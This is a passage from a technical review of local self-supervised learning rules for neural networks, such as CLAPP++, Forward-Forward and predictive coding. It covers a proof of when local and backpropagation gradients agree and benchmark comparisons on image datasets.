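When B is the identity and a sample's reference is its own activities h, the sample's score is hᵀh, which is the goodness used in Forward-Forward. SCFF is the self-contrastive Forward-Forward of Chen (2024). PhyLL (physical local learning) trains networks built from physical systems, such as sound waves in a cavity or light in a fibre.

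Some of the rules fit the common form only loosely. The table gives −x for Forward-Forward, but its usual loss, as Wu and colleagues write it, is logistic with a threshold. The function given for SCFF is correct for positive samples, but the two-term form reverses the sign of the threshold for negative ones. With θ = 2 and a negative sample of goodness 0.5, the usual loss pushes the goodness down with a strength of 0.18, whereas the common form pushes with 0.92. This doesn't affect the proof, which also works if the two terms use different functions.

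PhyLL's loss also differs between papers. *Backpropagation-free Training of Deep Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2023) describes a loss that depends on the difference between two goodness values and has no random reference vector. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024) describes a version that uses cosine similarity, which makes a separate normalisation step unnecessary.

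### The equality theorem

In local training, the weights Wₖ of layer k follow the gradient of that layer's own loss. In global training, every layer follows the gradient of the top layer's loss, which backpropagation carries down. The theorem says that both give layer k the same gradient under these conditions:

- Every layer is linear, so hₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁, with no normalisation between layers.
- Every Wₖ is a square matrix with orthonormal rows, meaning that the rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Such a matrix only rotates or reflects its input, and WₖᵀWₖ is the identity matrix I.
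- The reference at the top, c_L, is the reference at layer k after it has passed through the layers in between.
- B is either the identity in every layer or a trained matrix. A trained B can be any matrix, and it has already reached its optimum when the weights change.
- If B is trained, f is convex and the loss includes a penalty λ‖B‖², where ‖B‖² is the sum of the squared entries of B (the squared Frobenius norm).

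Square weights mean that every layer has the same number of units. Zihan and colleagues do not list the condition on the reference, but their proof uses it. CLAPP and Forward-Forward satisfy this condition because their references are activities of the same network. PhyLL does not, because its references are random vectors drawn separately for each layer, so the theorem does not cover PhyLL as the table describes it.

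The proof compares layer k with the top layer, L. Let R = W_L ⋯ Wₖ₊₁ be the product of the weight matrices above layer k. A product of rotations and reflections is also a rotation or reflection, so RᵀR = I.

1. The activities and the reference at the top are h_L = Rhₖ and c_L = Rcₖ.
2. Backpropagation gives the positive activities at layer k the gradient f′(u_L) RᵀB_Lc_L, where u_L = h_LᵀB_Lc_L is the top layer's score.
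3. The local loss gives them the gradient f′(uₖ) Bₖcₖ, where uₖ = hₖᵀBₖcₖ.
4. If Bₖ = RᵀB_LR, the two scores are equal, because hₖᵀRᵀB_LRcₖ = h_LᵀB_Lc_L. The vectors are equal too, because RᵀB_LRcₖ = RᵀB_Lc_L. So the two gradients agree.
5. When every B is the identity, Bₖ = RᵀB_LR holds because RᵀR = I.
6. When B is trained, take any candidate B_L for the top layer. The matrix RᵀB_LR gives layer k the same scores, and rotation leaves the sum of squared entries unchanged, so the two layers have the same loss. Every possible Bₖ corresponds to exactly one B_L in this way. The penalty makes the loss strictly convex, so it has a single minimum, and the minimum for layer k must therefore be RᵀB_LR with the best B_L.
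7. To get the gradient for the weights, both methods multiply by hₖ₋₁ᵀ. The same argument covers the negative sample, and a batch adds up the contributions of its examples.

Without the penalty, many choices of B would be equally good for a small batch, and with f(x) = −x the loss would have no minimum. The proof doesn't need to include how the best B changes with the weights, because the gradient of the loss with respect to B is zero at the minimum. The proof for equilibrium propagation similarly uses a zero gradient with respect to the network's activities.

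The theorem also treats the reference as a constant, whereas CLAPP updates the weights that produce it as well. The equality still holds, because backpropagation gives the reference at layer k the gradient f′(u_L) RᵀB_Lᵀh_L, and substituting Bₖ = RᵀB_LR turns this into the local gradient f′(uₖ) Bₖᵀhₖ.

### A rotation and a stretch

If f(x) = −x, B = I and the reference for a layer with two units is c = (1, 1), the local loss falls fastest when h⁺ moves in the direction (1, 1).

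Suppose the only layer above rotates its input by 90° anticlockwise. The reference at the top is then (−1, 1), so the top layer's activities should move in that direction. Backpropagation multiplies this vector by the transposed weights, which rotate it back by 90°, so the lower layer receives (1, 1) and the two methods agree.

Suppose the layer above doubles the first unit and leaves the second alone, so its weights are diag(2, 1). The reference at the top is (2, 1). The transpose doubles the first entry again, so the lower layer receives (4, 1). The cosine between (1, 1) and (4, 1) is 5/√34, or 0.857, an angle of 31°. Backpropagation gives the first unit a larger signal because the layer above amplifies it, but the local rule has no information about this amplification.

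When B is the identity, backpropagation's signal is the local signal multiplied by RᵀR. *Understanding Deep Contrastive Learning via Coordinate-wise Optimization* (2022) derives the same factor for deep linear networks trained with contrastive learning. For f(x) = −x, the local update can never point against backpropagation's, because the inner product of the two signals, cᵀRᵀRc, is the squared length of Rc. But the two can be close to perpendicular. If c = (1, 10) and the three layers above are each diag(2, 1), backpropagation's signal is (64, 10) and its cosine with the local signal is 0.25.

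### Layers that narrow

Most image classifiers have fewer units near the top, so their weight matrices cannot all be square. If each Wₖ has fewer rows than columns but its rows are still orthonormal, RᵀR is a projection P instead of the identity. P keeps the part of layer k's activities that reaches the top and removes the rest. With a local loss, layer k also learns from the part that the layers above discard.

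Zihan and colleagues' remedy is direct feedback, which replaces each layer's own reference with the top layer's activities for the other copy of the image. In a network of constant width, the update still equals backpropagation's. In a narrowing network, they prove that the update with direct feedback is at least as close to backpropagation's as the ordinary local rule's update is. The proof assumes a linear f, a batch of one, and the same reference for the positive and negative samples.

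With f(x) = −x, the best B has a simple formula that makes the result easy to check. Let d = h⁺ − h⁻. The loss is −dᵀBc + λ‖B‖², and its minimum is at B = dcᵀ/(2λ). Apart from a shared factor of 1/(2λ), the three methods send layer k these signals:

| Method | Signal to layer k |
|---|---|
| Local loss | ‖c‖² d |
| Local loss with direct feedback | ‖Pc‖² d |
| Backpropagation | ‖Pc‖² Pd |

The signal with direct feedback differs from backpropagation's only in the discarded part of d. The ordinary local signal has at least as large an error in that part, and it also gives the remaining part the wrong length. These two errors are perpendicular, so they cannot cancel.

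For example, suppose the next layer passes on only the first of two units, with d = c = (1, 1) and 2λ = 1. The local signal is (2, 2), the signal with direct feedback is (1, 1), and backpropagation's signal is (1, 0). Direct feedback reduces the distance to backpropagation's signal from 2.24 to 1. But the first two signals point the same way, so both have a cosine of 0.71 with backpropagation's. Under the theorem's assumptions, direct feedback corrects only the length of the update, and gradient alignment does not measure length.

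With larger batches, however, B has to fit many pairs at once, so the signal for one image mixes the vectors d of the whole batch, with weights that depend on how similar the images' references are. Backpropagation and direct feedback measure that similarity at the top layer, but the ordinary local rule measures it in the lower layer, where it includes the part that never reaches the top. With a linear f, backpropagation's update is exactly P times the update with direct feedback, for a batch of any size. Direct feedback can therefore improve the direction as well, though the theorem does not prove that it does.

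This improvement brings back part of update locking, because a layer that takes its reference from the top must wait until the other copy of the image has passed through the whole network. Another option is to avoid narrow layers. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, found that making a four-layer convolutional network 16 times wider closed nearly all of the gap between greedy and end-to-end self-supervised training on CIFAR-10.

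### Dropping one condition at a time

Zihan and colleagues tested the equality theorem on a linear network with six layers of 128 units. They used 1,024 MNIST images in batches of 32, with two 14×14 crops of the same digit as a positive pair. For each batch, they optimised every B to its minimum before comparing the gradients. They used the smooth function f(x) = log(1 + e⁻ˣ). With orthonormal weights, the cosine between the local and backpropagation updates was 1 in every layer.

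They then broke the conditions one at a time by fixing B at random values, starting from ordinary random weights, or adding rectified units. Each change reduced alignment. Removing both orthonormality and linearity reduced it further, most of all in the early layers. Restricting B to a low rank also reduced alignment, and lower ranks reduced it more.

The perfect score confirms the algebra, but it depends on a B that no running network would have. In a layer of 128 units, B has 16,384 entries, and the optimiser refitted them to every batch of 32 images. CLAPP instead updates B with a small Hebbian step at the same time as the weights, so B always lags behind its best fit.

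A second set of tests used networks that narrowed from 128 units to 4, halving at each layer. Direct feedback gave higher alignment than the ordinary local rule with both the linear and the smooth f. A third test dropped every condition at once. Zihan and colleagues trained a six-layer network of rectified units, 512 per layer, on MNIST for 20 epochs. They trained B by gradient descent along with the weights and measured alignment on test images. Direct feedback again improved alignment, and a fixed random B did worse than a trained one.

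### The best update a single matrix can give

In a network of rectified units, no fixed matrix can reproduce backpropagation's signal exactly. A unit that is off for a given image blocks the error passing through it, so the correct matrix changes from image to image. To see how much of the remaining gap comes from this limit, Zihan and colleagues define an optimal local update. It has the same form as the rule with direct feedback, but B is chosen to minimise the update's average squared difference from backpropagation's gradient instead of the layer's own loss. Computing this update requires backpropagation, so it is useful only for comparison.

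The rule with direct feedback came close to this yardstick on the MNIST network. That is a notable result, because B never sees backpropagation's gradient during training and still ends up nearly as useful as a matrix fitted to it. But being close to the optimal local update does not mean being close to backpropagation. Zihan and colleagues concede that the remaining gap in the early layers "may appear substantial", and they treat accuracy as the decisive test. (Their convolutional rules with higher alignment also scored higher on image datasets.)

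The "upper bound" is also less strict than its name suggests. It minimises squared error rather than maximising the cosine, and each rule trained its own network, so the two cosines come from different weights.

### One step breaks the condition

The theorem requires orthonormal weights at the moment of the update, so it applies throughout the thousands of steps in training only if the weights remain orthonormal.

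The weights cannot stay orthonormal after a training step that lowers the top layer's loss. Rotating a sample and its reference together leaves their product unchanged, and a trained B can undo any rotation, so this loss has the same value for every choice of orthonormal weights. Restoring orthonormality after each step would keep the theorem true but return the loss to its starting value.

A small example shows how quickly the two methods can separate. Let f(x) = −x and B = I, and start the upper of two layers at the identity. The lower layer sends it c = (1, 1) and d = (1, 0), and the learning rate is 0.1. One step changes the upper weights to

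[1.1, 0; 0.1, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The cosine between the local and backpropagated signals to the lower layer falls from 1 to 0.996. After ten steps on the same pair, with the lower layer held fixed, it is 0.85.

Depth can make the problem worse. According to *Understanding Deep Contrastive Learning via Coordinate-wise Optimization*, training a deep linear network in very small steps keeps WₖWₖᵀ − Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁ constant. If the weights start orthonormal, this difference is zero and stays zero, so neighbouring layers stretch the same directions by the same amounts. These stretches multiply across layers, so if five layers above a given layer each stretch one direction by a factor of 1.1, RᵀR stretches it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

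*Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) describes how a linear network with more than one layer drifts towards activities that vary in only a few directions when the altered copies of an image differ only slightly. The network's weights are then very far from orthonormal. It is easy to start with orthonormal weights, but contrastive training moves the network away from them.

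### Depth that adds nothing

A linear network of any depth multiplies its input by a single matrix, so one layer could compute the same function. If the weights are orthonormal, every layer holds a rotated copy of the input, and a linear probe on the top layer can do no better than one on the raw pixels. Zihan and colleagues similarly note in their comments on the proof that a lower layer can adjust its B to reach any optimum that the top layer can reach by adjusting its own. They add that the theorem does not extend to nonlinear networks.

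Orthonormal layers discard no information, so the conditions exclude the main difficulty of layerwise training, which is the information loss that Wang and colleagues found in greedy networks. The theorem shows that local and global training agree when the layers do not need to be coordinated.

Linear models can still be informative. Nam (2025), in *Position*, argues that researchers should solve layerwise linear models first because they preserve the core principles behind the training behaviour of nonlinear networks. Here, the linear analysis identified narrowing layers and restrictions on B as sources of misalignment, and relieving both constraints also improved alignment in nonlinear networks.

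Later work that relied on the theory has had mixed results. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* cites it as a reason to search for layerwise rules in self-supervised learning. The search used a three-layer network and five of the MNIST digits, and the resulting rules trained the network on the other five. The average loss was 17.11, compared with 22.47 when only the last layer learned and 5.50 for backpropagation. The rules achieved about a third of the improvement that backpropagation gets from training the lower layers. The search did not test CLAPP, but its result is a reminder that the linear theorem guarantees little about other networks.

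### The missing normalisation

Forward-Forward scales each layer's activities to length 1 before passing them on, and Zihan and colleagues say they could not extend the theorem to networks that do this.

The equality fails. If the top layer receives an input of length 1 and its weights are orthonormal, its output also has length 1, so its goodness is 1 for every image. The lower layers cannot change this, so backpropagation from the top layer's goodness gives them a gradient of exactly zero. The local rule still changes them. With f(x) = −x, a lower layer's update is proportional to h⁺x⁺ᵀ − h⁻x⁻ᵀ, where x⁺ and x⁻ are its normalised inputs, and this is zero only if the two inputs lie along the same line.

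Zihan and colleagues' analysis thus covers Forward-Forward only without normalisation, which it needs to learn in more than one layer, even though their abstract names it as an example. They restrict the rest of the analysis to rules like CLAPP, which have a trained B and no normalisation.

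## Local self-supervised learning: results in convolutional networks

Networks that classify real images break most of the conditions of the linear theorem, so only experiments can show whether a local rule matches self-supervised backpropagation in them. The usual test is the accuracy of a linear probe. On three datasets of small images, the CLAPP++ rule of Zihan and colleagues either scores higher than backpropagation with the same loss or comes within one percentage point of it. On ImageNet, it is still well behind.

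### From modules to single layers

Greedy InfoMax (Löwe et al., 2019) divides a network into modules and trains each with its own contrastive predictive coding loss. Backpropagation runs within each module, but no gradients pass between modules. Illing and colleagues considered the limit of one layer per module and argued that the update is still not local, because each synapse would need information beyond the network's activity and an exact replay of the negative samples. Their CLAPP rule removes both requirements by handling one pair at a time and broadcasting a single signal to the layer.

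To measure how much each simplification reduces performance, they trained a six-layer convolutional network for 300 epochs on the unlabelled images of STL-10. They cut each image into 16×16-pixel patches and fed these to the network one after another. The hinge loss in this table is the one CLAPP uses, max(0, 1 − u).

| Training method | STL-10 probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Contrastive predictive coding, full backpropagation | 81.1% |
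| Hinge loss, full backpropagation | 80.3% |
| Hinge loss, two modules of three layers | 77.6% |
| Hinge loss, three modules of two layers | 77.4% |
| Hinge loss, six modules of one layer | 75.0% |
| Greedy InfoMax, six modules of one layer | 75.6% |
| CLAPP | 73.6% |
| Supervised backpropagation | 73.2% |
| Supervised, one layer at a time | 66.3% |
| Untrained network | 21.8% |

Splitting the network into two modules lowers accuracy by 2.7 points, and going from two modules to three lowers it very little. Going from two layers per module to one lowers it by another 2.4 points. CLAPP is 7.5 points behind full contrastive predictive coding but slightly ahead of supervised backpropagation. That last comparison is weak evidence about learning rules, because a supervised network cannot use the unlabelled images that make up most of STL-10.

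Layerwise training sometimes outperforms end-to-end training. On UCF-101, a dataset of short videos of human actions, training with the hinge loss reached 41.6% accuracy layerwise and 36.1% end to end. Backpropagation is better at lowering the loss at the top layer, but a lower contrastive loss does not guarantee features that suit a classifier.

### Rules that need no contrast between features

*The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* (Halvagal and Zenke, 2023) presents latent predictive learning (LPL), which uses no negative pairs. A predictive term keeps each unit's activity similar across successive views of the same object. A unit whose activity never changes could satisfy this term, so a Hebbian term pushes activity to vary between objects. Zihan and colleagues list LPL's accuracy as 59.4% on CIFAR-10 and 63.2% on STL-10.

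SoftHebb, the method in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), is even simpler and scores much higher. The units of a layer compete for each input and learn by a Hebbian rule, without feedback, targets or any error signal. With up to five hidden layers and a linear classifier on top, it reached accuracies of 80.3% on CIFAR-10, 76.2% on STL-10 and 27.3% on ImageNet. These results are a useful baseline, since a rule that computes some kind of error ought to do better.

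In Self-contrastive Forward-Forward (SCFF), a positive example is an image added to itself, and a negative example is the sum of two different images. Each layer learns to raise its goodness for positive examples and lower it for negative ones. If a linear layer has activities u and v for two images, the two positive examples have goodness 4‖u‖² and 4‖v‖², and the negative example has goodness ‖u + v‖². The average positive goodness exceeds the negative goodness by ‖u − v‖², so the rule pushes the activities of different images apart. Unlike contrastive methods such as SimCLR, SCFF does not train a layer to respond similarly to two crops of the same image.

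Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, scored 80.75% on CIFAR-10 with the same three-layer architecture as SoftHebb, less than half a point above SoftHebb's result. They reached 77.30% on STL-10 with four layers and 35.67% on Tiny ImageNet with five. Training all the layers together instead of one after another gave 80.60% on CIFAR-10 and 77.14% on STL-10. The changing layer inputs that Wu and colleagues blame for Forward-Forward's error floor therefore did little harm in these shallow networks.

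Their explanation for this result is less convincing. They argue that updating a layer only rescales its activities, and that normalisation then removes the change. Taken literally, this would mean training a layer makes no difference to the layer above it.

SCFF also appears to beat backpropagation on STL-10, by 77.30% to 77.02%, but the backpropagation run was again supervised and could learn only from the few labelled images. For end-to-end self-supervised training, Chen and colleagues list SimCLR scores of 94.0% on CIFAR-10, 89.7% on STL-10 and 53.4% on Tiny ImageNet. Those scores come from different networks, but they are 12 to 18 points above SCFF's, and the whole line of work is still far from the best self-supervised results.

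### Blockwise training on ImageNet

Researchers have come closest to backpropagation on ImageNet by keeping large blocks. Siddiqui, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale*, trained the four main blocks of a ResNet-50 separately, each with the Barlow Twins loss. This loss compares two altered copies of each image. If Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, over a batch, between feature i of one copy and feature j of the other, the loss is

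Σᵢ(1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ².

The first term of the loss penalizes each feature for differing between the two copies, and the second penalizes different features for carrying the same information. A linear probe reached 70.48% top-1 accuracy, compared with 71.57% for end-to-end training.

The 1.1-point gap on ImageNet is small, but backpropagation still runs through the 9 to 18 convolutional layers in each block. The method removes most of the update locking between blocks but still relies on weight transport. *LoCo* (Xiong, Ren and Urtasun, 2020) overlaps neighbouring blocks so that some feedback from the upper block reaches the lower one. Neither result is evidence about rules that stop the gradient at every layer.

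### How CLAPP++ differs from CLAPP

Zihan and colleagues first made two changes to CLAPP that do not come from their theory. They replaced the image patches with SimCLR's altered copies, which use random crops, flips, colour changes and blurring. They also trained the probe on the combined features of several layers instead of one.

A convolutional layer computes the same features at every position in the image. The main change is that CLAPP averages these features over all positions before it computes the score hᵀBc, so the learning signal Bc is the same everywhere in the image. Backpropagation's error usually varies with position. Suppose one feature's error is 3 on the left of the image and 1 on the right. The best signal that is equal on both sides is 2, and its cosine with the true error is 0.89. If the errors are 1 and −1, the best common signal is zero and the feature learns nothing.

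CLAPP++ divides the map into regions and gives each pair of regions its own block of B. The weight from unit j to unit i, where i lies in region p, changes in proportion to

γ × (Σ_q B_pq c_q)ᵢ × φ′(zᵢ) × hⱼ.

Here c_q is the part of the reference that comes from region q, and γ is CLAPP's broadcast signal. B learns by the same Hebbian rule as in CLAPP.

In the brain, γ could be a neuromodulator, a chemical signal that reaches many cells at once. The sum over q could be input to a neuron's apical dendrites, the branches that extend towards the surface of the cortex and influence learning at the neuron's other synapses. Because a convolution uses the same weights at every position, the network must also add up the weight changes from the whole image. This step has no neural counterpart, a problem that Illing and colleagues had already set aside for CLAPP.

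Two variants also use the top layer. CLAPP++DFB takes its reference c from the top layer, using the direct feedback recommended in the linear theory for narrowing networks. CLAPP++both sums the CLAPP++ and CLAPP++DFB losses at each layer.

Giving every pair of regions its own block makes B very large. On CIFAR-10, the first layer's map has 64 regions with 128 features each, or 8,192 numbers, so its B has about 67 million entries. The layer itself has only about 3,500 forward weights. The network discards B after training, as supervised local methods discard their auxiliary heads, but it is a great deal of extra machinery for a rule whose appeal is economy. (The sharing of B within each region is already a way to save memory.)

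Zihan and colleagues checked whether the changes bring the updates closer to backpropagation's. They trained the networks on STL-10 for 100 epochs and measured gradient alignment on test images. Position-dependent B raised the alignment, and direct feedback raised it further, close to that of the optimal local update, which is the best that one matrix per layer can achieve. To make this comparison fair, they removed the position dependence from the top layer's loss, which left the accuracy almost the same.

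The conference version of the paper also contains a proposition that the local rule can exactly reproduce backpropagation's gradient when every position has its own block. No fixed matrix can do this once units switch off for some images, so the proposition must concern linear networks.

### Results on four datasets

The experiments use Illing and colleagues' six-layer network, which has 128 features in the first layer and 1,024 in the last two. Each run lasted 300 epochs with batches of 32 images, and a linear probe then measured the quality of the features. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from four runs with different random seeds.

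The table has two backpropagation baselines. The first uses the CLAPP++ loss at the top layer, and the second uses InfoNCE, the softmax loss used in contrastive predictive coding and SimCLR. The ImageNet column comes from the Paper Notes summary of the version of the paper that Zihan and colleagues presented at ICML 2026.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
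| Backpropagation, CLAPP++ loss | 80.49 ± 0.20% | 80.36 ± 0.26% | 37.55 ± 0.61% | 48.52% |
| Backpropagation, InfoNCE loss | 80.69 ± 0.84% | 81.97 ± 1.23% | 36.78 ± 0.73% | 55.19% |
| CLAPP++ without position dependence | 73.21% | 75.10% | 28.18% | – |
| CLAPP++ | 80.51 ± 0.27% | 78.66 ± 0.16% | 36.63 ± 0.32% | 42.55% |
| CLAPP++DFB | 80.65 ± 0.18% | 79.38 ± 0.17% | 36.70 ± 0.24% | 44.16% |
| CLAPP++both | 81.18 ± 0.18% | 79.62 ± 0.28% | 37.78 ± 0.67% | 42.49% |
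| SCFF | 80.60% | 77.14% | 35.67% | – |
| SoftHebb | 80.31% | 76.23% | – | 27.3% |
| CLAPP | – | 73.6% | – | – |
| LPL | 59.4% | 63.2% | – | – |

Position dependence provides most of the improvement, adding 7.3 points on CIFAR-10, 3.6 on STL-10 and 8.5 on Tiny ImageNet. Direct feedback then adds 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 points respectively. The new augmentations and the multi-layer probe together account for about 1.5 points on STL-10, the difference between the original CLAPP and CLAPP++ without position dependence.

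When Zihan and colleagues added position dependence to the top layer's loss in the backpropagation runs, it made no difference. This fits their explanation, because backpropagation already sends a different error to each position in the lower layers.

### How close the match is

On CIFAR-10, CLAPP++both beats backpropagation with the same loss by 0.7 points, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. On Tiny ImageNet the two are level. On STL-10, CLAPP++both trails backpropagation with the same loss by 0.7 points, again with no overlap, and trails the InfoNCE run by 2.4 points.

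The results differ on ImageNet, where the best local variant, CLAPP++DFB, is 4.4 points behind backpropagation with the same loss and 11 points behind backpropagation with InfoNCE. The two backpropagation runs differ by about 6.7 points because of the choice of loss, so the 4.4-point gap is the better estimate of the accuracy lost to local learning. CLAPP++both, the best variant on the three smaller datasets, is the worst of the three variants on ImageNet.

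The January 2026 preprint does not specify whether the backpropagation runs used the multi-layer probe. If the probe for those runs read only the top layer, the comparison favoured the local methods. Chen and colleagues found that combining the last two layers of their STL-10 network raised its accuracy by 1 point, which is more than CLAPP++both's lead on CIFAR-10.

The backpropagation runs are also modest by current standards, as Zihan and colleagues acknowledge. They expect better results from ResNets and from nonlinear projection heads, the small networks that SimCLR places between the features and the loss. Chen and colleagues report that methods like SimCLR need large batches or stored samples to supply enough negative pairs, and the batches here contained 32 images. The table therefore shows only that local learning does nearly as well as backpropagation in this network with this kind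 of loss. It is much weaker evidence on whether local rules can replace self-supervised backpropagation as people use it.

The state-of-the-art claim also needs qualifying. According to the preprint, every CLAPP++ variant with position dependence beats SCFF on all three smaller datasets, but on CIFAR-10 plain CLAPP++ is slightly behind, at 80.51% against 80.60%. The preprint's table also uses SCFF's scores from joint training. SCFF's layer-by-layer score on CIFAR-10, 80.75%, is higher than CLAPP++DFB's as well, so only CLAPP++both is ahead. On STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet, all three variants beat SCFF by 1 to 2.5 points.

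The preprint by Zihan and colleagues left out SoftHebb, which reaches 80.31% on CIFAR-10 with no error signal, but the conference version includes it. The networks also differ in depth, since SoftHebb and SCFF used three layers on CIFAR-10 and CLAPP++ used six. In the official abstract, Zihan and colleagues claim the best results for "layer-wise SSL", whereas in the preprint they claimed them for local self-supervised learning in general. The narrower wording is right, because blockwise training counts as local by some definitions and does far better on ImageNet.

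CLAPP++ saves memory because a layer can update without waiting for a backward pass through the rest of the network. Paper Notes reports that it reduced peak memory by 38% on STL-10 and 59% on ImageNet. CLAPP++DFB can save a little more, since all its layers share one reference vector. But the method has so far been applied only to plain stacks of convolutions, and it is unclear how to define a separate loss for each layer when shortcut connections carry activity around that layer.

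### Wider layers

Increasing width is another way to close the gap. Mansur and Zylberberg trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with the Barlow Twins loss, either end to end for 1,000 epochs or one layer at a time for 250 epochs each. In the layerwise runs, every layer had its own two-layer projection head, so training still used backpropagation through that head. They evaluated the features by classifying each test image by a vote among the 200 most similar training images, so the scores are not comparable with those of linear probes.

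| Width | Layer by layer | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 63.60% | 67.69% |
| 4× | 71.98% | 75.85% |
| 8× | 75.37% | 77.32% |
| 16× | 77.03% | 77.83% |
| 32× | 78.29% | 75.39% |

The reversal at 32× appeared in all three runs, but part of it comes from a decline in the end-to-end network. In one run, that network peaked at 77.43% after 260 epochs and then got worse. Gradually reducing the learning rate raised its final score to 77.08%, which halved the lead of layerwise training. The comparison otherwise favors the end-to-end baseline, because Mansur and Zylberberg chose every setting to suit end-to-end training and reused it for the layerwise runs. They chose these settings at widths of 1× and 8×, though, so the settings may suit the widest network less well.

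Widening also helped layerwise training more than end-to-end training in an eight-layer network. Making the network 16 times wider added 12 points to layerwise training and 0.07 to end-to-end training, but layerwise training still finished slightly behind. With the SimCLR loss, end-to-end training also kept a small lead at every width. Layerwise training did better at the greatest widths on CIFAR-100, but this result comes from a single run.

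Widening the network probably helps because a wide layer has room to keep information that its own loss does not reward, so more of it is available to the next layer. But the number of convolutional weights grows with the square of the width, from about 390,000 at 1× to almost 400 million at 32×.

The experiments also show that a local method can beat backpropagation without optimising the loss better. In the widest four-layer network, end-to-end training reached a lower Barlow Twins loss than layerwise training but classified less accurately. Mansur and Zylberberg found that the differences between class averages became concentrated in fewer directions late in end-to-end training, whereas in the layerwise network they spread out further with each added layer. Small leads over backpropagation, such as that of CLAPP++both on CIFAR-10, may have a similar cause.

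### Backpropagation substitutes with a self-supervised loss

A local self-supervised rule can also keep the loss at the top layer and replace backpropagation with another way of sending the error down. Zihan and colleagues tried this with direct feedback alignment, which sends the top layer's error to each layer through fixed random weights. It scored 52.3% on STL-10, compared with 79.38% for CLAPP++DFB, which also sends a signal directly from the top layer but through trained matrices.

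They also tried incremental predictive coding, using the PCX library of Pinchetti and colleagues. For each loss, they searched over three values for the number of settling steps and three step sizes.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, backpropagation | CIFAR-10, predictive coding | STL-10, backpropagation | STL-10, predictive coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with labels | 72.41% | 71.92% | – | – |
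| CLAPP | 65.68% | 45.62% | 78.36% | 36.75% |
| LPL | 73.65% | 47.68% | 70.29% | 51.21% |

Predictive coding is half a point behind backpropagation when trained with labels, but 19 to 42 points behind with self-supervised losses. Zihan and colleagues conclude that the method does not extend easily to such losses. Negative pairs are not the cause, because predictive coding also fails with LPL, which does not use them.

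The near-parity when training with labels is less impressive than it looks, because the backpropagation run scored 72.41%, about 17 points below the seven-layer network that Pinchetti and colleagues trained with backpropagation. In their better-trained networks, incremental predictive coding fell well behind backpropagation.

The proofs that link predictive coding to backpropagation do not depend on the loss, so the failure must come from running the method outside the proofs' conditions. Newer versions that restore those conditions, such as the spiking precision and forward updates of Qi and colleagues, might do much better, but Zihan and colleagues tested only the incremental form.

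Some of the same researchers have since compared the two approaches in *Self-supervised local learning rules learn the hidden hierarchical structure of high-dimensional data* (Delrocq, Wu and colleagues, 2026), using artificial data in which simple features combine into more complex ones over several levels. Rules that approximate backpropagation by sending errors directly from the top layer failed to learn this structure, while layerwise self-supervised losses succeeded.

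## What the equivalence arguments assume and what they predict

Proofs that a local rule matches backpropagation depend on a few recurring conditions, such as feedback through the forward weights or a network that has fully settled. Ordinary deep networks break most of these, so whether the rule can train them depends on how much its updates differ from the gradient and how large a difference still allows learning.

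### The conditions side by side

In this table, "symmetric weights" means that the feedback path uses the transpose of the forward weights. "Full settling" means that the activities stop changing before the weights change.

| Rule | Equivalence | Networks covered | What must hold | What fails first in a deep nonlinear network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | Approximate | Linear, one hidden layer | Forward weights align with the random feedback | Alignment stalls |
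| Kolen-Pollack feedback | Limiting | Layered networks | Equal updates and equal decay on both paths | Feedback weights may converge too slowly |
| Standard predictive coding | Limiting | Feedforward networks | Symmetric weights, full settling, a weak or small output error | Settling |
| Predictive coding with fixed predictions | Exact | Feedforward networks | Symmetric weights, full settling, predictions kept from the forward pass | Settling, if the steps are small |
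| Predictive coding on a timed schedule | Exact | Layered networks | Symmetric weights, a step size of 1, one layer updated per step | The step size, if it has to be below 1 |
| Equilibrium propagation | Limiting | Networks that settle to an energy minimum | Symmetric weights, full settling, a vanishing nudge | The nudge if one-sided, otherwise settling |
| Local self-supervised learning | Exact | Linear, constant width | Orthonormal layers, a matrix B that is the identity or at its optimum | Linearity |
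| Supervised layerwise losses, Forward-Forward | None | – | – | – |

*Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models* (2022) relates predictive coding, equilibrium propagation and contrastive Hebbian learning, an older two-phase rule, through a common limit in which the target barely changes the activities.

Symmetric weights are harder to give up than the other conditions. *Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems* (2026) explains why equilibrium propagation needs them. The method's gradient formula differs from that of backpropagation through time by one transpose, so the two match only when the connections are symmetric. AsymEP, a variant for asymmetric networks, restores the equality by changing the settling dynamics, but the network still has to supply the transpose.

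Settling can fail without obvious signs. Li (2026), in *A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks*, found that standard predictive coding gave non-trivial updates to only 4 layers of a 20-layer fully connected network, even with 30 settling steps. Goemaere and colleagues raise the possibility that only mislabelled or badly misclassified images produce errors large enough to reach the lower layers, in which case different layers would learn from different parts of the data.

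A nudge that is too large can reverse an update. In a small simulated physical system with synthetic data, *Symmetric Equilibrium Propagation for Thermodynamic Diffusion Training* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.73 between the one-sided estimate and the true gradient, compared with +0.77 when nudging in both directions. Reducing the nudge strength β increases the variance of the estimate, which grows as 1/β², so halving β quadruples the variance.

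### How much agreement learning needs

Suppose a rule changes the weights w by −ηg, where g is its update direction and η the learning rate. The loss L has smoothness M if its gradient ∇L changes by at most M for each unit of distance the weights move. Then

L(w − ηg) ≤ L(w) − η ∇L·g + ½Mη²‖g‖².

The second term on the right is the gain from moving downhill, and the third is the most that curvature can take back. Since ∇L·g = ‖∇L‖ ‖g‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, the loss is certain to fall if

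cos θ > ηM‖g‖ / (2‖∇L‖).

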